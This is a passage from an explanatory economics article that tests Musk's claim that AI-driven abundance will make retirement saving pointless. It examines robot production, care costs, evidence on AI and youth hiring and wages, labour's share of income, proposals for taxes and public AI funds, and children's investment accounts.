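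The hands are the hardest part of Tesla's Optimus robot to build. In a 2025 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post, Musk said a human hand has 27 or 28 separate ways to move. Forearm muscles move most of the hand by pulling on tendons. Tesla could not buy suitable actuators, the motors that move the joints, at any price, so it had to design its own. A year later, the hands were still not durable enough, and the AI that controls the robot was also unfinished. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, noted that the rival makers XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same hurdles, so the problem isn't just that Tesla is slow.

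Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks to generate training data, which would be a sensible way to make progress. The plan also suggests that the robots still have a lot to learn. Language models could train on the text already on the internet, but nobody has recorded a comparable amount of data on physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

Tesla's first robot line in Fremont is designed to make 1 million robots a year. Musk said Tesla is at least a year away from making 20,000 a week, which is about that rate. To reach a billion robots by the end of 2036, the world would have to make 1 million in 2027 and then double its output every year, making 512 million in 2036. The car industry, which is more than a century old, makes around 90 million vehicles a year worldwide. If the first million robots came in 2028 instead, doubling output every year would produce only about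 half a billion by the end of 2036.

Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and as Musk pointed out, production can go only as fast as the slowest of them. That could make yearly doubling difficult, though it is not an absurd rate for a new product with huge demand. Economists who spoke to Fortune in January had similar doubts because robots are expensive and tend to be specialised, and firms adopt them slowly.

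### What stays scarce when goods are cheap

Growth figures are averages over everything an economy makes, and some things barely get cheaper even when the average rises fast. For example, if everybody in Boston becomes six times richer, they will bid six times as much for the same land and for places at the city's most exclusive school.

Services that depend on human time get more expensive for a different reason, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Suppose that in an hour a furniture worker makes 10 chairs and a care aide helps one old person wash and dress, and both earn $20. New machines then let the furniture worker make 100 chairs an hour, and over time the wage rises to $200. The aide still helps one person an hour, but employers have to pay aides about $200 too, or they will leave to make chairs. The labour in a chair still costs $2, while an hour of care has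 gone from $20 to about $200.

This is known as the Baumol effect, and it has been present in the United States for decades. In the official price index, quality-adjusted television prices have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2000, while the price of hospital services has roughly tripled.

The effect is mostly harmless for people who work, because their wages have gone up too and they can still afford the aide. It is much worse for retirees, who buy a lot of care and no longer earn wages. For an old person living on a fixed sum, care would cost ten times as much while chairs stayed as cheap as ever, so this kind of growth would be a reason to save more.

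Households headed by someone aged 65 or over spent about $60,000 on average in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Housing took a little over a third of that and health care about 13 per cent, or roughly half in total. If robots cut the price of everything else by 90 per cent but left housing and health care unchanged, the average bill would fall to about $33,000 a year. That would help a great deal, but someone would still have to pay the rest. Some older people also face much higher bills than the average. A private room in a nursing home had a median price of $127,750 a year in 2024, according to the care company CareScout, and much of that pays for staff.

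Musk would reply that AI and robots will provide the care. At Davos he said humanoid robots could help with the shortage of carers in ageing societies (Sun, 2026). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he has also predicted that within five years everyone will have better medical care than anyone can get now, and that robot surgeons will outnumber human ones within the decade.

The prediction of abundance has some support. In a Microsoft study from October 2026, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, an AI system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of very hard simulated cases, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. If expert diagnosis becomes nearly free, a large and expensive profession will have to change. But an 85-year-old with dementia usually has a diagnosis already. She needs someone to notice that she hasn't eaten and to help her get safely to the toilet at night. Automating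 that care would take a reliable robot with very good hands, which is the part of the technology that is furthest behind.

The Baumol effect also depends on wages rising elsewhere. If robots replace the furniture worker altogether, nobody offers care aides $200 an hour, and laid-off workers may compete for care jobs and push the price of care down. Full automation could therefore make even human care cheap for anyone who still has an income. Retirees would have the most trouble paying for care if AI succeeded only partly, making most workers richer but leaving care to people.

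The outlook for housing is more mixed. Robots could build houses cheaply, and driverless cars would make long commutes easier, so people could live farther from work. But zoning rules would still limit what people can build. About four in five older American households own their homes, so rising land prices would hurt them mainly through property tax, while older renters would face the full increase.

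### Musk's dates so far

Bessent disputed only the forecast's timing, and Musk's record gives him good reason. In 2016 Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the country by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said there would be more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. By the end of September 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly 3.2 million driverless kilometres in total, 苏 reported, which is what about 150 ordinary American cars drive in a year. The service's mileage is growing by more than 10 per cent a week, but it is six years late and still tiny. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Musk now expects customers' own cars to drive without supervision "next year", meaning 2027.

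The Roadster sports car has slipped further. Musk unveiled it in 2017 for production in 2020, and Tesla now plans to start in 2028.

Optimus is following the same course. At a conference in November 2025, the investor Ron Baron described the plan to Musk as a million robots in 2026 and 10 million after that, according to The Singju Post's transcript. In January 2026 Musk said Optimus would be handling complex industrial tasks by the end of the year. That October, Tesla was making its first production-quality units, and Musk was still listing what they could not do.

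His forecasts about software have held up much better. In January he said that AI could surpass human intelligence as early as 2026 (Umeh, 2026). Whether it has depends on which tasks one counts. AI has proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but it still fails most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Even so, the prediction looks more plausible now than it did in January. He has since told the G20 that sometime in 2027 no human will be able to compete with AI at writing software, which also looks quite possible.

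Musk's retirement claim depends mostly on the kind of forecast he gets wrong. He estimates that software supplies only the first 20 to 30 per cent. The rest has to come from machines that Tesla and its rivals must design, build by the hundred million and find the electricity to run.

Any estimate of how late abundance might arrive is a guess. If it is delayed by eight years, like the Roadster, it will arrive in 2044 instead of 2036, and a worker who is 50 now will be 68. But the Roadster's delay stretched a three-year promise to eleven years. If the ten-year forecast for abundance stretched in the same proportion, abundance would arrive in about 2063, when that worker would be 87.

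## What AI has done to jobs and wages so far

When Hawley said in July 2026 that he had seen no evidence of AI bringing new jobs and higher wages, there was little sign of mass unemployment either. The US unemployment rate was still 4.0 per cent in November. But hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. If AI is already changing the job market, it is mostly by making jobs harder to get.

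### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which is roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

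Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent. In the other three groups it rose by about 10 per cent. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022. They had 89, or 19 per cent fewer. About half of that gap is growth that the exposed jobs missed, and the rest is the fall in their number of young workers. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2 per cent.

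Employment of older workers (aged 35 to 49) in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of economy-wide job losses, but young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so what happens to them barely affects the total. The gap for young workers is still growing, and by the same measure it was 15 per cent in July 2025.

The researchers also looked at what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where more of the use was to help people with their work. One possible explanation is that new graduates offer mainly textbook knowledge, which a language model also has, while experienced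 workers know things that nobody has written down.

This gap opened because firms hired far fewer young workers into jobs exposed to AI. Young workers already in those jobs left or lost them less often than before.

### France and Canada

French researchers found much the same. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, combined official records of hiring and departures with a survey of how firms use AI. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations, which included translators and journalists, and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. The difference comes to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. It is smaller among older workers, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en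 CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

Departures of young permanent staff also fell, by 23 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent in the least. Suppose a firm with 100 young employees used to hire 20 and lose 20 each year. After changes of that size, it would hire about 14 and lose about 15. Its headcount would barely change, but graduates would find about six fewer openings there. This is why the Banque de France's *Generative AI* can report a sharp fall in hiring but no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and those that don't.

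In Canada, a new Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) reported that hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier paper from the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew through December 2025 regardless of jobs' exposure to AI.

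*The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that Canada's weak youth job market is concentrated among teenagers, more than 20 per cent of whom were unemployed by the middle of 2026. Teenagers mostly work in shops, restaurants and similar places, where a language model can't do much of the job. But the Bank of Canada has found that unemployed people in occupations highly exposed to AI have had more trouble getting hired since 2019, relative to others, while the rates at which people lose or leave their jobs have differed little. AI may therefore be adding to a slump that has mostly other causes, though a trend that began in 2019 can't all be due to ChatGPT.

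### Separating AI from everything else

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they measure exposure. The main US measure used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to rate which tasks a language model could help with. The French researchers also had a model rate tasks, but considered whether a job requires physical presence or dealing with people. Other researchers count what workers use AI for. A hospital clerk whose employer bans chatbots would rank high on the first measure and low on the last. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other measures and got similar results, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

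A bigger problem is separating AI's effect on hiring from the effects of other changes at about the same time. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and many firms had hired too many office workers during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring.

Interest rates do not seem to explain the American gap. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the figure was 17.8. But the sensitivity measure mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss some effects of higher rates on software or finance.

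The pandemic explains more of the decline in exposed occupations, but apparently not all of it. These occupations boomed in 2020, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could be a correction. But exposed jobs were already back at their usual relative level by November 2022, and they then lost another 17 points over more than three years. If firms had only been correcting their overhiring, the fall should have stopped much sooner.

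Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll data and still found an effect of AI. They also found slower growth in jobs exposed to AI that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

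Their result weakens most when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, which halves the gap to about 9 points. The other half could be due to something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is best at the kind of work graduates do, controlling for education also removes part of the effect they are trying to measure.

The gap also appears smaller in national data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2.2 per cent from 2022 to 2024, and could have been zero. In the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, it was 13.2 per cent over about the same period. AI probably accounts for some of the fall in large firms' hiring of young people, but the 19 per cent figure should not be applied to the whole country.

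A broader estimate has the same problem. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, extended the trend in white-collar jobs from 2005 to 2019 and compared it with actual employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that they found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend predicted. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so roughly 800,000 of the missing jobs did not exist in 2023 either. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

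The researchers say the missing workers are people who were never hired, and caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also be responsible. But they found that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, while that share hardly changed across the whole economy.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

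Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people a month. The count could be too high because executives who overhired in 2021 may prefer to blame AI, and the French Treasury has noted that firms sometimes use it as a cover for other reasons. It could also be too low because some companies may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. The count also excludes people whom companies decided not to hire because of AI.

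Goldman also estimated that employment in construction tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. AI created these jobs, so Hawley's "no" would have been too strong by December. However, the layoffs should not be subtracted from this figure, because they are a running total over three and a half years and some of those people have found other work, whereas the construction figure is a number of jobs at one time. A laid-off copywriter in Chicago is also unlikely to become an electrician in Texas, and many of the construction jobs will end when the building stops.

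### Wages

Evidence of higher pay is harder to find. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in the occupations where people use Claude most. It found no effect on employment. It estimates the lost wages at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The effect was 10.7 per cent in the lowest-paid quarter of jobs and 24.3 per cent among service workers, with no significant effect on top earners.

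Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. This is nearly the opposite of the finding from the ADP data, where young people in exposed jobs fared worse than others in hiring, but their base pay rose about as fast as everyone else's. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, and firms rarely cut salaries, so some of AI's effect on pay may be hidden or still to come.

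The pandemic may also partly explain the Apollo result. Restaurants and warehouses raised pay quickly when they were short of staff. Low-paid workers in more exposed jobs may have benefited less, which could look like an effect of AI. It is also odd that top earners showed no such effect, since programmers are among the heaviest users of Claude. Still, a small effect on wages is plausible, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay grew a little more slowly for people in exposed jobs who stayed at the same firm. Neither study found the broad rise in wages that Hawley said would be great.

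### The bill to collect better data

Hawley told Raw Story that he wanted to know "what jobs AI is creating, what jobs AI is destroying" and what it is doing to wages. His bill with Warner, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would provide some of that information. As introduced in November 2025, it would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many vacant positions they had decided not to fill, substantially because of AI. The department could extend the requirement to some private companies and would publish the results.

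The question about vacant positions is the most useful part, because the studies mostly find an effect on hiring, which layoff counts can't detect. If the companies that cut graduate hiring most also reported leaving many posts empty because of AI, the case that AI caused the cuts would be considerably stronger. If hiring had fallen just as much at companies that reported no such decisions, interest rates or the pandemic would look like better explanations. The reports would not settle the question about wages, since they would count only people and positions.

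Companies often don't know whether AI is the reason they employ fewer people. If a team of ten gets an AI coding agent, two people leave during a weak quarter, and the manager does not replace them, the manager could honestly blame either AI or the weak quarter. Companies also have reasons to slant what they report, just as they do in public announcements. In 2025, New York state began asking employers that filed required notices of mass layoffs whether automation had caused them, and none said yes in the first few months.

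New jobs would be even harder to count. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* warns that existing statistics don't adequately capture work created by new technologies, and reports from established companies would miss many of the jobs that start-ups create. Reporting would also add paperwork, though large employers already keep detailed records of whom they hire and dismiss. Even rough reports would be useful, especially if the department checked them against payroll records.

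Congress had not passed the bill when Hawley spoke to Laslo at the end of July 2026. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Saving from a late or interrupted wage

A slow start to a career is expensive for a young person. Suppose a woman plans to save $3,000 a year from the age of 22 until she retires at 67, and her investments grow by 5 per cent a year after inflation. She would retire with about $503,000. If she can't find a steady job until she is 25, and saves nothing before then, she would have about $426,000. Missing the first three of 45 years reduces the total by 15 per cent because the earliest savings have the longest time to grow. To catch up, she would have to save about $3,540 a year from the age of 25, possibly out of a lower salary than she had expected.

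Musk's advice would further reduce the retirement savings of a young worker who has already lost three years of saving to a bad job market. If she stops saving at 25 because she expects abundance, she will lose her employer's matching contributions and depend entirely on the forecast being right.

The studies have found no comparable loss of jobs among office workers of 50, so they can probably keep saving for now. But hiring has slowed for older workers too, and those who lose their jobs may be out of work for a long time. They have reason to save more while they are still earning, and to keep some of the money where they can reach it without the early-withdrawal penalty on retirement accounts.

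Careers can also stall without job losses. Researchers who tracked 1.3 million mid-career professionals found that 24.2 per cent had gone at least five years without a promotion or meaningful raise, according to CBS News' *Nearly 1 in 4 white-collar workers is stuck in a mid-career stall*. They estimated that these stalls cost tens of thousands of dollars in lost wages and weaken retirement security. The data cover 25 years, so AI did not cause most of the stalls, but fewer openings at other firms would make them harder to escape.

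The payroll data end in June 2026, and the best AI agents have improved a great deal since then. If these agents start to replace experienced workers too, many people will lose the wages they save from just when they need savings to live on. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that the government should prevent this by keeping people in work, Irwin and Brown report. Instead of relying on cash payments, he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, so that people would still have wages to save from.

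## Whether abundance would reach people who own little

Sperling wants to keep people in work because most Americans have so far shared in growth through their wages. Musk's third premise is that everyone will share in abundance regardless of what they own, and his critics attack it more than any other. Bernie Sanders challenged it in a December 2025 video. According to Common Dreams, he called Musk's promises of free housing and the best medical care "wonderful news", then asked, "How will this utopia come about?" He also asked how a young nurse with children would buy food after losing her job.

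Abundance might not reach people who own little, because a robot that grows food does not give a nurse any claim on that food. She needs an income to buy it, or a government that will provide one.

### Wages and capital income

Income from production goes either to people who work or to people who own things. The labour share is the part that workers receive, about 60 per cent in the United States. The rest is capital income, such as profits, interest and rent. Suppose AI and robots triple the country's output, after inflation, while the labour share falls to 15 per cent or, in a milder case, to 30 per cent:

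| | Before | Output triples, labour share 15% | Output triples, labour share 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 45 | 90 |
| Capital income | 40 | 255 | 210 |

If a country became three times as rich while labour's share of income fell from 60 to 15 per cent, total wages would fall by a quarter and capital income would rise more than sixfold. Families living only on wages would, on average, be poorer than before.

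If output triples while labour's share of it falls from 60 to 30 per cent, total wages still rise by 50 per cent. They would fall only if the labour share dropped below 20 per cent.

Even if total wages rise, some workers can lose. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which wages fall for workers whom AI can replace as it improves, and rise for those whose work it complements. The winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, but someone would have to require them to do so.

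### How far the labour share could fall

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that workers' share of income will eventually fall to almost nothing. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers to run them, so the rich pushed wages up and their own returns down as they accumulated capital. But they think his argument will hold once robots can run the machines, because adding machines will then no longer raise wages.

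Ownership would then matter far more than it does now. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Among the poorer half of the country, about half of wealth is real estate, mostly people's own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City does not help produce chips or robots.

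Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise to 50, 60 or even 70 per cent, but doubts that it will reach 100. For that to happen, either people must become worthless at every task, or capital must keep growing faster than labour forever. Investors stop adding machines when the return no longer covers the machines' loss of value plus the 3 to 5 per cent a year that investors want for waiting. Fast progress raises the return they need, because better models make existing machines lose value faster. If a $100,000 robot loses 10 per cent of its value each year, an investor who wants 4 per cent must earn $14,000 a year from it. If it loses 30 per cent, the investor must earn $34,000.

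Others doubt the premise. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Long (2026) argues that Congress should not change the tax base on the assumption that labour income will decline. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, points out that people found new work when farm jobs disappeared. According to Slashdot, he also finds it contradictory to imagine an AI that does everything while property law stays the same. If he is right, a retirement account would not be safe in such a world either, because it is also a legal claim.

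Albrecht's middle range seems the more useful guide for someone retiring by 2046. Trammell and Patel give no date for full automation, and robots that can do most physical work still seem some way off. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, find that labour keeps a substantial share of income as long as some essential tasks need people, although inequality may rise for a long time first.

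That does little to support Musk's claim, however. The abundance he predicts requires machines that do nearly everything, and wages would distribute the least in that case. The more fully his first premise comes true, the more his third depends on prices, politics or ownership.

### Falling prices

Falling prices would need no new law and cost the Treasury nothing, but they would not help Sanders's nurse if she had no income.

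Low costs also don't guarantee low prices. Suppose a plumber charges $50 for a job that a robot can do for $5. If ten companies rent out such robots, competition will push the price towards $5. If only one company has a good enough robot, it can charge $45 and still win every customer. Growiec and colleagues think AI tends towards the second case, because training the best models is extremely expensive while copying them is nearly free. They suspect AI companies are keeping prices low for now to grow.

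In August 2026, Sam Altman said, "I think money will still matter in ten years," according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026). He warned that AI was more likely to concentrate wealth than to spread it, and that cheaper goods would not ensure a fair distribution because ownership and control would still matter. Altman also expects abundance, so his disagreement with Musk is mostly about who gets it. If he is right, owning assets will become more important, which is a reason to have a retirement account.

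### Taxes and payments

Musk is right that a rich enough country could easily afford to look after everyone. The obvious way to provide his universal high income is for Congress to tax the owners of the machines and send everyone money. Paying $50,000 a year to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost $13.5 trillion, which is more than 40 per cent of today's GDP and well over twice what the federal government collects. But if output tripled and labour's share of income fell to 15 per cent, capital income would be about $79 trillion, and a 17 per cent tax on it would cover the payments.

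Musk's other suggestion, that the government create the money, would raise much less. The Federal Reserve has issued a little over $5 trillion in cash and bank reserves. If the economy grew by 10 per cent a year and prices held steady, people and banks would want to hold roughly 10 per cent more of it each year. The government could therefore issue about $500 billion of new money a year, or about $2,000 per adult, without causing inflation. At 30 per cent growth, the amount per adult would be less than $6,000. These amounts would increase as the economy grew, but a high income for everybody would still require taxes.

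Vinod Khosla says that money will stop mattering in 2036 only if politics permits it, which largely means sharing the benefits of AI. Lichtenberg explains that Khosla treats finding the political will to do this as a separate problem from building the technology. Sanders doubts that the will exists. He noted that Musk had spent more than $270 million helping to elect Donald Trump, whose administration, Sanders said, was taking health care away from 15 million people. Trammell and Patel are more hopeful, provided that democracy survives. They argue that governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard, and that governments would no longer need to do so if machines did the work. Voters may also object less to taxing inherited capital than to taxing wages.

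A tax on capital could be harder to collect than to pass. Capital moves abroad more easily than people, and faster growth would make it move faster. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor sends all new investment to the other country, and returns are 5 per cent a year, it takes around a decade for that country to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the first. If returns are 100 per cent, it takes a year. They conclude that a lasting tax on capital would require international agreement, which they expect to become harder to reach.

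Economists also disagree about what to tax. Taxes on wages would raise a shrinking share of output. In the example above, a 30 per cent tax on wages raises 18 per cent of output before the change and 4.5 per cent after it.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, propose shifting towards consumption taxes while humans are still the main consumers, and returning the revenue to everyone in equal payments. They show that a steady consumption tax does not discourage new investment and is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. A 25 per cent tax on purchases corresponds to a 20 per cent tax on both.

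Retirees would notice the tax on existing wealth. A retiree with $400,000 in a Roth account, who has already paid income tax on the money, could buy only $320,000 worth of goods with it. The equal payments would more than make up for this loss for people with small accounts, but not for those with large ones.

Growiec and colleagues prefer to tax capital, including computing hardware and robots. They accept that a tax on AI software, charged per unit of text a model processes, could reduce inequality for a while. But they expect software to become so plentiful that hardware earns nearly all the income, and a software tax would then raise little. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly delay taxes on robots and hardware until a later stage, when AI systems absorb much of what the economy produces, because taxing machines earlier discourages companies from building them.

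Albrecht thinks that mistake would reduce workers' earnings. If savers want 4 per cent after tax and the tax takes half, an investment has to earn 8 per cent before anyone will make it. Companies will then not buy machines that would earn 6 per cent, and workers who still need machines to do their jobs will produce and earn less. The objection is strongest while people still work, and most of today's workers will be saving or retiring during that period.

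No country has a permanent basic income, as Growiec and colleagues note. Experiments have generally found that the payments improve well-being and do little to reduce work. Alaska comes closest in the United States, having paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend was $1,000 in 2025.

### A public stake in AI companies

Sanders has proposed an AI fund similar to Alaska's. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public half of the largest AI companies (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) reported that the act would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay every American $1,000 a year out of a 5 per cent dividend.

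The arithmetic is correct, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of 340 million people. But few technology companies pay dividends close to 5 per cent, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments. The payments would also be far below a universal high income. To pay each person $20,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need about $140 trillion, most of the wealth of all American households. The fund's companies would have to become 20 times as valuable, which is conceivable only if something like Musk's forecast comes true.

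A public fund would be useful whether or not the forecast is right. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public stakes as a form of insurance. The shares pay out if AI takes over most work, when wages and the taxes on them dwindle. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but people still have their wages. The insurance works only if the government buys the shares before everyone knows how valuable the companies will be.

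The bill has serious legal and political problems. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would control the fund's votes and board seats. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* highlighted how much power this would give a few officials, and voters who distrust AI billionaires may also distrust political appointees.

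The idea has some Republican support. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice President JD Vance has said that Trump favours giving Americans a stake in AI companies but prefers "pre-distribution" to cash. Pre-distribution means giving people ownership in advance instead of taxing the owners later. Trump has discussed government stakes with AI companies, but as of July nobody had published any details.

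Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may like the idea of such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. A fund that bought shares at boom prices could leave the public with losses.

According to Sanders's bill, 67 countries have public funds, including Norway. Texas and New Mexico have used theirs for decades, mainly to pay for education, but none of the American funds was built to replace wages.

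### Shares for every child

Trump Accounts are the only scheme of this kind that the federal government has started. *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'* (Lin, 2026) reports that the White House counted nearly 70 million accounts by October 2026, more than 60 million of them opened by automatic enrolment. Bessent put total deposits at just over $9 billion, an average of only about $130 per account.

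The Treasury's $1,000 deposits cost roughly $3.6 billion for each year of births. Michael and Susan Dell's $6.25 billion gift helps some children who were born too early to get a deposit. It provides $250 each to 25 million children aged 10 or under who live in areas where the median income is below $150,000.

The Urban Institute, a research group in Washington, warned that without clear targeting the accounts would mostly benefit wealthy families, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent calls Mamdani 'leader of the Democratic Party'*. One reason is that families can add up to $5,000 a year. Suppose two babies each get the $1,000, and investments return 5 per cent a year after inflation. If one family adds nothing and the other adds the maximum every year, the first child will have about $2,400 at 18 and the second about $143,000. If neither touches the money until 67, the first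 will have about $26,000, enough to cover an average older household's spending for five months, and the second will have nearly $1.6 million.

The Dells' gift narrows the gap slightly, and the Treasury could narrow it further by giving more to poorer children. As they stand, the accounts spread ownership, since even $2,400 of shares is more than many families have, but rich children will still own far more than poor children.

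Musk has become the largest donor to a scheme that he once told Ray Dalio nobody would need. On 19 October 2026 he promised every American child one SpaceX share. Ten days later he called saving for the distant future pointless. On 25 November he raised the gift to two shares, one from SpaceX and one from himself. He described shares as "stakes in the future economy", a description that also fits the investments in a 401(k).

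At that day's closing price of $127.44, two shares were worth about $255, or nearly $18 billion for 70 million accounts. SpaceX will issue new shares for its half, which reduces every existing owner's stake by about 0.5 per cent. Musk owns around 45 per cent of the company, so he bears nearly half of that cost on top of his own gift. SpaceX is due to transfer its shares in December, and Musk will give his in June 2027, when he is first allowed to.

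SpaceX's gift may turn out smaller than it appears. The company says it will contribute to "currently active" accounts, but according to Lin it has not said whether these include accounts that parents have yet to claim. Most of the 70 million accounts were opened automatically, so excluding unclaimed ones could reduce the cost by billions of dollars. Families with the least time and financial knowledge are presumably the least likely to have claimed an account.

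Musk also says he will give every child another share each year. He could afford to, since he owns about 6 billion SpaceX shares, enough to give away 70 million a year for more than 80 years. A child born now who received 18 yearly shares at the present price would have about $3,600 by adulthood at the same 5 per cent return. Even if SpaceX then became ten times as valuable, the young adult would have $36,000, which is a good start in life but wouldn't replace a career's wages.

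Growiec and colleagues would also object that people can eventually sell these shares. They think everyone's basic stake should be non-transferable, or ownership will become concentrated again. Families generally have to keep donated shares for five years or until the account's childhood period ends, whichever comes first. After that, a 19-year-old who needs rent money can sell them to someone better off. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many quickly sold theirs for very little.

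Trump Accounts also don't help a 45-year-old who owns no shares. Trump has proposed a version for adults that might, but Congress would have to create it.

### What workers already own through their 401(k)s

Many American workers have owned part of the AI industry for years, often without choosing to. Their 401(k)s typically hold index funds, which buy shares in hundreds of companies in proportion to each company's value. At the end of 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla together made up about a third of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. These seven also sell phones, advertising and groceries, so the figure overstates how much of the index is AI. Many 401(k)s put new savers into a target-date fund, which also holds bonds and foreign shares, so a young worker's fund might have a fifth of its money in the seven companies.

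Retirement accounts are the most developed way for AI profits to reach ordinary workers, and using them needs no new law. But only about half of private-sector workers take part in a retirement plan at work, and many of those who do have saved little. At Vanguard, one of the largest 401(k) managers, the average balance at the end of 2024 was about $148,000, but the median was about $38,000, though some savers had other accounts elsewhere.

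The gap in retirement account ownership between high-income and low-income households is widest just before retirement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that among households with workers aged 51 to 64 in 2019, about nine in ten of those with high incomes had money in a retirement account, compared with one in ten of those with low incomes. Many Americans own no shares at all, inside or outside retirement accounts. Trammell and Patel report that this was true of 42 per cent of Americans in 2022, and Bessent said in June 2026 that 38 per cent of households had no stake in the stock market.

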